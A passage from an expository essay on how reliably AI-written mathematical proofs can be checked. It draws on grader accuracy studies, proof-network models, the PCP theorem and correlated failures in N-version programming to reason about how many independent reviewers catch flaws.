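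A statement's meaning can change when definitions change, even if its wording stays the same. Arthan mentions changing definitions, along with mistakes, as a reason to check the proofs one cites. Some earlier mathematicians counted 1 as a prime. Under their definition, the statement that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way is false, because another factor of 1 can always be added.

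### Other routes to the same result

OpenAI announced the theorem on quantum games together with nine other results, and within weeks other mathematicians had published work related to several of them. Sienicki and Sienicki sort this work by what it confirms. Their review isn't independent, as they helped to write some of the assessments that they summarize, but the distinctions are useful:

- **A stronger theorem.** OpenAI had proved that a problem about finding nearby points in a lattice is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400). Z. Song then published a proof for a much larger factor, just below n^(1/8). If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, whether or not OpenAI's proof is sound.
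- **A separate counterexample.** S. Zhou independently found a pair of groups that refutes Connes's conjecture. OpenAI had claimed infinitely many such groups. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw, but the claim of an infinite family still depends on that proof.
- **Reuse of a method.** Other mathematicians adapted OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, one that finite systems cannot approximate in a certain sense. This tests the construction but does not provide a second route to the result.
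- **A related result.** J. Liu worked out when a volume inequality that OpenAI had proved becomes an equality. That does not confirm the inequality, and one reviewer still found the proof too compressed to check completely.

Even for these famous problems, only some of the follow-up work provided what the parallel formula requires. Zhou and Liu worked independently of OpenAI's project, but they disclosed using AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so tendencies shared by OpenAI's models may have influenced their work.

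People can also look for a second proof after reading the first. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) gives new proofs of theorems from an AI-written paper about unit fractions, which are fractions with numerator 1, as in 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The AI paper devotes four sections to its first theorem, which the new paper proves by a different and much simpler argument. But both papers prove the second theorem with the same argument based on divisors. A flaw in that argument would affect both papers, so counting them as two independent proofs would overstate the support for the theorem.

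Judging whether two proofs are really different is harder when they are long. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) proposes measuring the difference by computer. Developers could use such a measure to steer a group of AI agents towards different approaches. It could also match an AI proof with the most similar proof that people already understand, so readers could focus on the parts that differ. But even proofs with very different overall structures may not be independent, because both may cite the same false lemma. Finding that out requires tracing what each proof depends on.

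### How belief spreads through a proof

Most theorems never get a complete second proof, yet mathematicians are often almost certain of them. To explain this, Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, treat a proof as a network of claims instead of a chain. Deduction carries support forwards from axioms to theorems, but support also runs backwards, because a claim becomes more believable when it has consequences that a mathematician already believes. Philosophers call this backward reasoning abduction.

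In their model, an imaginary reader starts out slightly inclined to believe each claim, with a probability of 75% in their main examples. The reader then goes back over the claims again and again, and may change their mind about one depending on whether they currently believe its neighbours. If β is the strength of a link between two claims, the error rate for a single step is

ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β))

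and each neighbour that the reader believes multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by e^(2β). At an error rate of 1%, that factor is 99. The final degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that the reader holds it to be true.

In the model, widespread doubt can suddenly give way to near certainty as the error rate falls, much as water freezes when the temperature drops slightly. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition. The influence of one claim on another fades exponentially along any single path, but in a well-connected network the number of paths can also grow exponentially. Once this growth offsets the fading, confidence in one part of the proof can spread to all of it, which cannot happen in a simple chain.

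Viteri and DeDeo tested whether real proofs are connected enough by analysing the networks of 48 formal proofs written in Coq, including those of the four-colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and of four human-written works: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's 1995 paper on Fermat's Last Theorem. For most of the formal proofs, the transition came at an error rate of about 10%. At a 1% error rate, average belief in the final theorem was 98.9% for the four-colour theorem and over 99.9% for Gödel's. It was 94% for Wiles's much smaller network of 142 claims, whereas a chain of 142 steps would be sound only 24% of the time at the same error rate.

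The networks also contained modules, groups of claims more closely linked to each other than to the rest. In the model, a reader can become sure of one module while still doubting the others, and doubts about a module tend to stay inside it. Viteri and DeDeo call the boundaries between modules firewalls. They also found that if backward reasoning from the conclusion becomes far stronger than deduction, support no longer flows up from the axioms, and overall confidence can fall.

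Viteri and DeDeo's account plausibly explains why mathematicians feel so certain, but it measures belief rather than truth. They acknowledge that a flawed theorem may have many reasonable consequences, and that belief in it may grow just as explosively. All 48 of their Coq proofs had already passed a machine check, so they had no flawed formal proofs for comparison. Disbelief spreads through the network as easily as belief, and the reader's initial inclination helps determine which prevails. Wiles's flawed 1993 manuscript would probably have scored about as well as the published paper, because most of the argument was the same.

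A step that depends on three lemmas normally needs all three, so the links in the network are also not alternative routes in the sense of the parallel formula. If one lemma is false, the step has no proof. The model treats each lemma as a separate piece of evidence, so two true lemmas can outweigh a false one. That may be how people form beliefs, but it doesn't make the step valid. A firewall can likewise confine a reader's doubts about a lemma, but if the lemma is false, a theorem that needs it is still left without a proof.

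### Spot checks and the PCP theorem

If structure doesn't contain errors, checking steps at random will reliably find them only when they are common. If 10% of the steps in a 1,000-step proof were flawed, a careful reader who checked 50 random steps would find at least one flaw more than 99% of the time. But one flaw can be enough to ruin a proof, and if it had only one, the same 50 checks would find it only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reader would have to check 950 steps.

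The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the early 1990s, shows that a formal proof can be rewritten so that spot checks work. The rewritten proof is longer, but a program can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The program always accepts the rewritten version of a correct proof. If the statement has no proof of the given length, the program rejects any purported proof at least half the time. The chance that twenty independent tests all accept it is less than one in a million.

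The rewriting works by spreading every error across the whole text. As a simple example, you can record two numbers by treating them as the slope and starting height of a straight line and listing the line's height at 1,000 points. Two different lines meet at most once, so changing either number changes at least 999 entries. Comparing the new list with the old one at a random point will almost certainly reveal the change.

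PCP constructions use polynomials, which can hold far more information than a line. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so they differ on at least 99% of any 10,000 points. Roughly speaking, the construction turns the claim that every step of the proof is valid into the claim that a certain polynomial is zero everywhere. One invalid step makes the polynomial non-zero at almost every point, so a few random checks will reveal it. Other checks confirm that the text lists the values of a polynomial, or something very close to one.

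The PCP construction can't be applied directly to an informal proof, because it needs exact rules for what counts as a valid step. Somebody has to formalize the proof first, and a kernel can then usually check every step quickly. The PCP theorem is more useful, in principle, to someone who wants to verify a proof without reading or storing all of it.

### Whether AI proofs keep this structure

Lemmas help most when people can understand them separately and reuse them. Asher and Pellegrino compared four Lean libraries that AI systems wrote with little human review against Mathlib and two other libraries where people review every contribution. They counted inline claims, which are facts that an author proves inside a longer proof and that no other proof can cite. They also measured how much of each library's text was in declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) that the library used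 exactly once, and what share of its declarations were private, meaning that no other file could use them.

| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used exactly once | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
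| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI systems wrote more inline claims and made more of their declarations private, which hides them from other files. The two groups differ less clearly in reuse, since FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti are within the human range. Purpose may matter as much as authorship. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs written by people has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in private declarations.

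*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured how much repetition their intermediate claims saved. If a proof needs the same calculation in five places, the author can write it out five times or prove it once and cite it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible savings, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Some of the gap was due to automated tactics, which generate long proofs from short commands. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%.

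Aryal also replaced each use of an intermediate claim with the claim's proof. This should lengthen a proof that uses its claims repeatedly, because the same argument then appears several times. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs became shorter, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Many of the claims in OpenAI's proofs divide the text without avoiding any repetition, like the ten lemmas in series.

A December 2026 study uses the term compression debt for the amount of a proof that is written out in full instead of split into reusable named lemmas. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written blog's summary of the study's abstract, the researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib's 156,127 theorems. The agents' proofs had much more compression debt and were about 20 times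 as long as human proofs of statements of similar length. The summary doesn't explain how the researchers allowed for automation, which Aryal found to be the main reason OpenAI's proofs are longer.

The study also found that both people and AI agents are less likely to build on a theorem with high compression debt, so such a theorem is tested less through use. This matters little to the correctness of these 192 theorems, because Lean has checked every step. It matters more for an informal AI proof written the same way, where a false claim in the middle of a long argument may be used only once and have no name to look it up by.

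Poor structure can also hide the steps that most need attention. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes that OpenAI's proof about quantum games is correct, since it has a Lean version. But he complains that the paper explains routine preparations at length and then introduces the crucial idea in its fourth section as if it were obvious. When people write like this, he suspects they are hiding something.

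These habits may not last. The new paper on unit fractions suggests that an AI model could make many of the same simplifications if given the original paper, and that AI writing can improve a great deal after a few rounds of specific criticism. People alone are unlikely to simplify thousands of proofs. According to Barlark, the compression debt study found that years of review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent.

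## How many flaws one reading catches

Most of the examples so far assume that a reader catches 90% of flaws. Experiments suggest this is about right for a careful person checking about a page of mathematics. Good AI models catch about the same share of flaws in short proofs, but they also reject many sound proofs. For research papers, the measured rates are mostly lower and the evidence is much thinner.

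### Mathematicians checking short proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight research mathematicians four short arguments for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. He told them that students had written the arguments. One was sound and three contained serious errors. The mathematicians thought aloud as they read, and six finished all four in under ten minutes.

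According to *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012), one of the eight readers disagreed with the rest about one argument, and two disagreed with the rest about another. If the majority was right both times, the group missed between one and three of its 24 chances to reject a flawed argument, for a detection rate between 88% and 96%.

Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they checked short proofs. The students spent proportionately more time looking at surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, probably to work out why one line followed from another. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

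Some disagreements may reflect different standards rather than missed errors. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus and found them substantially divided over whether to accept it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. A mathematician who noticed a gap but thought it too small to matter could have accepted the argument without missing the gap.

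Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary arguments than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted argument and 39% a visual one, but agreement on the other three was above 98%. This suggests that mathematicians largely share standards for ordinary arguments, but it is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because deciding what kind of argument counts as a proof is easier than finding a subtle error in one.

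### From experiments to refereeing

A referee's detection rate is probably lower than the one in Weber's experiment. His participants knew they were looking for mistakes and had only a few lines to read, while Greiffenhagen's interviewees described passing quickly over anything plausible. If half of a paper's flaws are in the passages that a referee reads closely, and the referee catches 90% of those, the overall detection rate is only about 45%. The rate can be much higher if the referee chooses the passages that contain most of the flaws.

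Time is another limit. Weber also gave his participants four harder arguments, of the kind a colleague might submit to an expository journal, and stopped them after 45 minutes. Five of the eight had reached only the first two arguments, so they were spending about 20 minutes on each. At that pace, an average referee, who spends eight to ten hours on a paper, could check fewer than 30 such arguments.

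*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly written by either undergraduates or other mathematicians. Their evaluations of the same argument changed with the stated author. Experiments that use "student" proofs may therefore overstate how critically mathematicians read each other's work. This would fit Voevodsky's complaint that readers hardly ever check a trusted author's work in detail.

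Medical journals have measured their referees more directly, by sending them manuscripts with deliberate errors. The referees typically reported fewer than half. This result only partly applies to mathematics. Many of the planted errors concerned the design or interpretation of a study, where a referee has to rely on what the authors report. As Greiffenhagen notes, a mathematical paper can in principle be replicated simply by reading it, so a mathematician who reads a faulty step closely has a better chance of recognising it. But referees in both fields may be short of time, or may stop listing errors after finding a fatal one. The medical trials are therefore better evidence of how many errors referees report under ordinary conditions than of how many an expert could find by reading closely.

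In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved a range of marks out of seven. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested matched the human marks as closely as the two graders matched each other. Marks are an imperfect measure of detection, though, since two graders can see the same error and deduct different amounts for it.

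### AI graders and the trouble with accuracy

An early large test of AI graders also produced one of the best estimates for people. In 2025 Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs that AI models had written for competition problems. Thirteen judges, mostly former olympiad contestants, marked each proof correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge independently makes a mistake with probability e, two judges agree with probability

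(1 − e)² + e²

and setting this equal to 0.904 gives e ≈ 5%.

This 5% includes both false acceptances, where a judge passes a flawed proof, and false rejections, where a judge fails a sound one. Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. About 57% of the proofs were flawed, so if every mistake was a false acceptance and the judges' mistakes were independent, a judge passed about 9% of the flawed proofs and caught about 91%. This is close to the assumed detection rate of 90%, but after the first several hundred proofs, an AI model gave the judges a list of possible problems with each one.

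GPT-5, the best AI grader in this test, correctly judged 89.3% of a separate set of 292 proofs after one reading. By the calculation above, a single human judge was right about 95% of the time; the 90.4% figure for people measures how often two judges agreed. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.0% when it was also given the official solution to each problem, so knowing a correct proof apparently doesn't make it much easier to see what is wrong with a different one.

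A useless grader can also have respectable accuracy. Of the 292 proofs, 64% were flawed, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 64%, slightly more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models check formal proofs, 247 of the 300 were sound, so accepting everything would have scored 82%. Every model's accuracy in that test was lower on the flawed proofs alone.

Naik and colleagues avoided this problem in April 2026 by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A grader that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The models scored between 77% and 88%, averaged over three sets of olympiad-level proofs and three prompts. Smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13 percentage points higher than that of the leading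 models, and their false rejection rate was only about one point higher.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When one strict prompt told models to check the proof step by step, most accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many sound ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may object to something the rest of the proof resolves.

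The graders in these tests also used different definitions of a flawed proof. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges allowed minor omissions, while Naik and colleagues, in two of their sets, counted a proof as incorrect if it lost even one of seven marks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of AI solutions to recent olympiad problems, a step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if it is otherwise valid. A difference of a few percentage points between tests may therefore be due more to how the proofs were marked than to the model.

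### Rejecting a proof without finding the flaw

Weber describes an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics undergraduates assessed a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. AI graders have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Naik and colleagues gave a small open model, GPT-OSS-120B, 140 flawed proofs and told it to presume each one incorrect unless absolutely convinced otherwise. It still identified the actual error in only 108, or 77%.

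In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with a stronger model. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote proofs for 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and for 200 university textbook problems. Mathematics doctoral students marked the first step that broke each flawed proof. GPT-5.4 then read each proof once and had to either accept it or name the first wrong step.

GPT-5.4 rejected 189 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs (96%), but its overall scores imply that it correctly identified the flawed step in only 133 of the 197 (68%). On the university problems, it rejected 66 of 70 flawed proofs and correctly identified the flawed step in 42 of the 70 (60%).

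The detection rate d in the formula for undetected flaws is the chance of catching a particular flaw. An estimate of 96% is probably too high, because a proof with several flaws gives the reader several chances to reject it. If each flawed proof had two flaws and the reader caught each one independently 80% of the time, the reader would reject 96% of the flawed proofs. But 68% may be too low, since a reader who names a later step that fails because of the first error still gives the author a good clue. For short olympiad proofs by an older model, the most useful value of d is probably between the two.

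Wang and colleagues also broke each proof into small inferences and checked some of the suspicious ones in Lean. This barely changed how many flawed proofs GPT-5.4 accepted, but it reduced false rejections of olympiad proofs from 33 to 14.

### The price of strictness

Whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm depends on how many of the proofs are sound. Suppose GPT-5.4 judged 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, with the same error rates it had on the olympiad proofs. It would accept about 710, only four of them flawed, and reject about 290, two-thirds of them sound.

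If 900 of the 1,000 proofs are flawed, as might happen when a model attempts hard open problems, the same reader would accept about 115. Around 37 of these, or almost a third, would be flawed.

For open problems, rejecting the rare correct proof can be the worse mistake, because nobody may look at it again. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections and measured how many flawed proofs a grader could reject within it. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader to solve. One of their tests used solutions to the research-level First Proof problems. This table gives the share of flawed solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected:

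| Method | No false rejections | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| OSVerify | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 58% | 62% | 63% |

Ordinary voting caught many more flawed solutions when more false rejections were allowed. OSVerify, which searches for possible errors and then judges each one separately, gained less from this. Nie and colleagues suggest that OSVerify does better because the model judges specific objections more reliably than whole solutions. It ranked a real error above a spurious one 90% of the time, but gave a flawed solution a worse score than a sound one 68% of the time.

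These rates are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each method's rejection threshold using the same sound solutions they used to measure false rejections. A reviewer of new proofs has to set the threshold in advance and may reject more sound proofs than intended.

### Research-level proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between short exercises and research. Sun collected 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof problems, of which experts judged 11 sound and 10 flawed. GPT-5.4 read each proof as a whole in three separate trials. It got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it identified a step that was wrong.

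| Proofs | Reader | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, one reading | 8 of 197 (4%) | 33 of 153 (22%) |
| Olympiad, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with Lean checks | 8 of 197 (4%) | 14 of 153 (9%) |
| University, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, one reading | 4 of 70 (6%) | 22 of 130 (17%) |
| University, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with Lean checks | 6 of 70 (9%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |
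| Research, Sun | GPT-5.4, one reading | 2.3 of 10 (23%) | 2.7 of 11 (24%) |
| Research, Sun | Agent that expands every step | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 (27%) |

The false acceptance rate for a single reading rises from 4% on the olympiad proofs to 23% on the research proofs, while the false rejection rate hardly changes. Novelty may be part of the reason. According to Sun, the flawed proofs that were accepted presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. All the simpler methods that Sun tried repeatedly accepted one of these proofs, which was by Aletheia.

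Other explanations are possible. GPT-4o wrote the olympiad proofs, and its mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of the newer systems that attempted First Proof. Ten flawed proofs is also a small sample. Even a reader who accepts only 5% of flawed proofs in the long run would accept at least two out of ten about 9% of the time.

Sun's own method makes an agent write out each step in more detail and give a source for every fact it uses. If the agent can't justify a step, it doesn't accept the proof. It accepted none of the flawed proofs, but it also did not accept three of the sound ones because they relied on conventions that experts leave unstated. One problem, for example, involved dividing by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, and those entries can be zero. Specialists assume they are positive for the matrices in question, but the agent did not. An author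 could fix this by adding a sentence, so this kind of false rejection is less harmful than reporting an error that doesn't exist.

The First Proof problems and discussions of them are public, so a model may have seen them during training. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the model had come across this material. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when he simply asked it to find flaws or gaps. He suspects it had learned from First Proof material online, so he doesn't take the perfect score as evidence that the simple prompt is better.

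Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that separately checking each theorem's conditions would have caught three of the four faulty proofs that their search for suspicious phrases missed. This requires knowing the exact conditions, which is harder in a new subject than in olympiad algebra.

There is less evidence that length itself lowers detection. Length made little difference to the strongest models in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, though few of those proofs were long. Nie and colleagues' First Proof solutions were much longer than their Putnam solutions. With 16 votes and at most 5% false rejections, the same model caught 36% of the flawed First Proof solutions and 38% of the flawed Putnam ones. On *Hard2Verify*, another set of competition problems, it caught 69%. The choice of problems and solutions evidently mattered more than length over this range.

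### Proofs of hundreds of pages

Wang and colleagues' olympiad proofs broke down into about 16 small inferences on average, so a 1,000-step proof is more than 60 times as long. If GPT-5.4 raised false alarms at the same rate per step, it would make about 16 mistaken objections to such a proof. Almost no proof of this length would pass, sound or not, so a pass-or-fail verdict would be useless.

A list of objections could still be valuable. If 1% of the 1,000 steps were flawed and the model located 68% of those flaws, it would report about seven real errors along with the 16 false ones, and miss about three. Checking 23 objections is much less work than checking 1,000 steps. But somebody has to check them well, because models can present easily fixed problems as serious ones, as they did in the AI analyses of Masullo's draft.

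This calculation assumes that a long proof is many short ones placed end to end. But a flaw in a long proof may come from a mismatch between a definition on page 20 and its use on page 200. A reader who sees only one piece of the text can't notice such a mismatch or a missing part, such as the one on quasithin groups. One-page proofs contain few flaws of this kind, so tests on them can't show how often readers catch such flaws.

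For people, fatigue and lack of time probably lower detection further, as they did for Hales's referees. AI models don't tire in the same way, but they may still read page 300 less reliably than page 1. Models newer than GPT-5.4 should do better, but the 12 rounds of AI review that missed the error in the Manin constant paper used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. If the rounds were independent and each had more than about a 22% chance of catching the error, there would have been less than a 5% chance of all 12 missing it. This example was hand-picked, so it shows how low d can be for one flaw, not what it is on average.

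Measuring d for long proofs is hard mainly because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a 300-page paper. Long proofs that people or AI agents have formalized could help. Researchers could plant errors in some copies of the informal text and give altered and unaltered copies to different readers. They would know where the planted errors were, and the formal proof could help them decide whether other objections were justified. The formal proof would have to follow the text closely, since one that took a different route could leave a flaw in the text unnoticed.

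## Whether independent reviewers miss the same flaws

A single reading misses too many flaws to make a long proof dependable. Repeated review solves this only if different readers overlook different flaws, in which case a handful of readers is enough even for a very long proof. If readers tend to overlook the same flaws, adding more of them soon stops helping.

### The formula for k readers

Suppose k readers check a proof, and each independently has probability d of catching any given flaw. They all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. A step then contains an undetected flaw with probability p(1 − d)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one in a proof of n steps is

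1 − (1 − p(1 − d)ᵏ)ⁿ

In the basic example, 1% of steps are flawed and each reader catches 90% of flaws, so a 1,000-step proof starts with ten flaws on average. One reader leaves an average of one undetected, two leave 0.1 and three leave 0.01. The chance that at least one flaw goes undetected is 63% with one reader, about 10% with two and 1% with three. This assumes that a single reader's objection is enough to get a flaw repaired, and it ignores the effects of false alarms.

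When the risk is small, it is almost equal to the average number of undetected flaws, np(1 − d)ᵏ. Setting that equal to an acceptable risk r and solving for k gives the number of readers needed:

k = log(np/r) / log(1/(1 − d))

To keep the risk at 1%, a 1,000-step proof needs three readers, a 10,000-step proof four and a million-step proof six. If readers catch only half of the flaws, 1,000 steps need ten readers and a million steps need 20. Because the number of readers grows with the logarithm of the proof's length, the total work of reading grows only slightly faster than the proof. This is the best mathematical argument for repeated review, and it assumes that readers miss flaws independently of one another.

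### Flaws that every reader misses

Now suppose that 2% of flaws are invisible to every reader, and that the rest are slightly easier to catch than before, so each reader still catches 90% overall. The 1,000-step proof has an average of 0.2 invisible flaws. However many people read it, the chance that it contains at least one is about 18%. If b is the share of flaws that are invisible, the risk can never fall below

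1 − (1 − bp)ⁿ

This floor rises with the length of the proof, from 2% for 100 steps to 86% for 10,000. It would fall to 1% for a 1,000-step proof only if at most one flaw in 1,000 were invisible.

An invisible flaw is one that the kind of reader doing the reviewing cannot see. Somebody may still find it by using the theorem and reaching a contradiction, or a proof assistant's kernel may reject the step.

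### Why separate readers miss the same flaws

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the flaps of its A310. Many engineers assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

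Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is wrong even if the teams have no contact at all. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For proofs, the programs become readers, the inputs become flaws, and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen reader misses flaw x. Two readers chosen separately both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all flaws gives

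E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all flaws are equally hard to catch. If some are harder than others, two readers will both miss a flaw more often than independence predicts, simply because they both struggle with the hard ones.

In the example with invisible flaws, the average miss rate is 0.1, so independence would give a 1% chance that two readers both miss a given flaw. The variance in miss rate between flaws adds 1.65 percentage points, which brings the chance to 2.65%. If one reader misses a flaw, the next therefore has a 26.5% chance of missing it too, compared with 10% under independence.

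The effect can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) presents a toy case with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

How often two readers miss the same flaw does not determine how well ten readers would do. The table below compares three cases for a 1,000-step proof. A single reader misses 10% of flaws in each case. The number of flaws that two readers both miss is the same in the second and third cases, but in the second, difficulty varies smoothly across flaws (as a beta distribution) and no flaw is completely invisible.

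| Readers | Independent misses | Smoothly varying difficulty | 2% of flaws invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.3% | 18% |

If flaws vary smoothly in how hard they are to find, adding reviewers keeps reducing the number missed, but more slowly than if reviewers missed flaws independently. An experiment that compares reviewers only in pairs can't distinguish this case from one where every reviewer misses certain flaws.

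Majority voting can make a flaw that most readers miss even more likely to go undetected. If 60% of readers miss a particular flaw, a majority of three readers will miss it 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, all nine will miss it only 1% of the time. Majority voting therefore suits flaws that most readers catch.

### Choosing readers who differ

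Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. If A and B are two kinds of reader, the probability that one of each both miss a flaw is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of reader struggle with the same flaws and negative if each is good at finding what the other misses. So in theory, two different kinds of reader can catch more flaws between them than two independent readers would.

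Suppose half of the flaws are in calculations and half are conceptual. Reader A misses 19% of the calculation errors and 1% of the conceptual ones, and reader B does the reverse. Two readers like A would both miss 1.8% of flaws, but A and B would both miss only 0.19%. In a 1,000-step proof where each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that at least one flaw gets past both readers is 17% with two As and 2% with one of each.

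Littlewood and Miller also found that when one good result is enough, the best choice is to spread the versions as evenly as possible among equally good methods. This fails if one method is much worse. Suppose B missed 20% of the calculation errors and 50% of the conceptual ones. A and B together would then miss 2.2% of flaws, so a second reader like A would be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They think it is reasonable to expect some benefit from diversity, but its size has to be measured.

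### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

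The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes resemble ones made in mathematics. The specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can fail when a computer rounds numbers. Programmers at both universities made these shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them.

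Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were small, that students had written them without proper development standards or enough testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, used a development method close to the one Avizienis favoured and also found that failures were not independent.

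The critics were right that a student exercise of a few hundred lines can't settle how large systems behave, and Knight and Leveson had said so themselves. But nobody in the dispute produced data showing independent failures. Knight and Leveson also point out in their reply that programs can fail together because of faults that look unrelated. Two readers of a proof might likewise overlook the same flaw for different reasons, one because they misunderstand a definition and the other because they make a mistake in a calculation.

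Redundancy still helped in the experiment. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or by a factor of nearly 20. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 600. In NASA's experiment, groups of three did about 30 times better than single programs. Adding readers to a proof may similarly help a lot, but far less than the simple formula predicts.

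### Shared errors in language models

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has revived because AI models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Models can also review a proof many times cheaply, but they may have more in common with one another than Knight and Leveson's students did.

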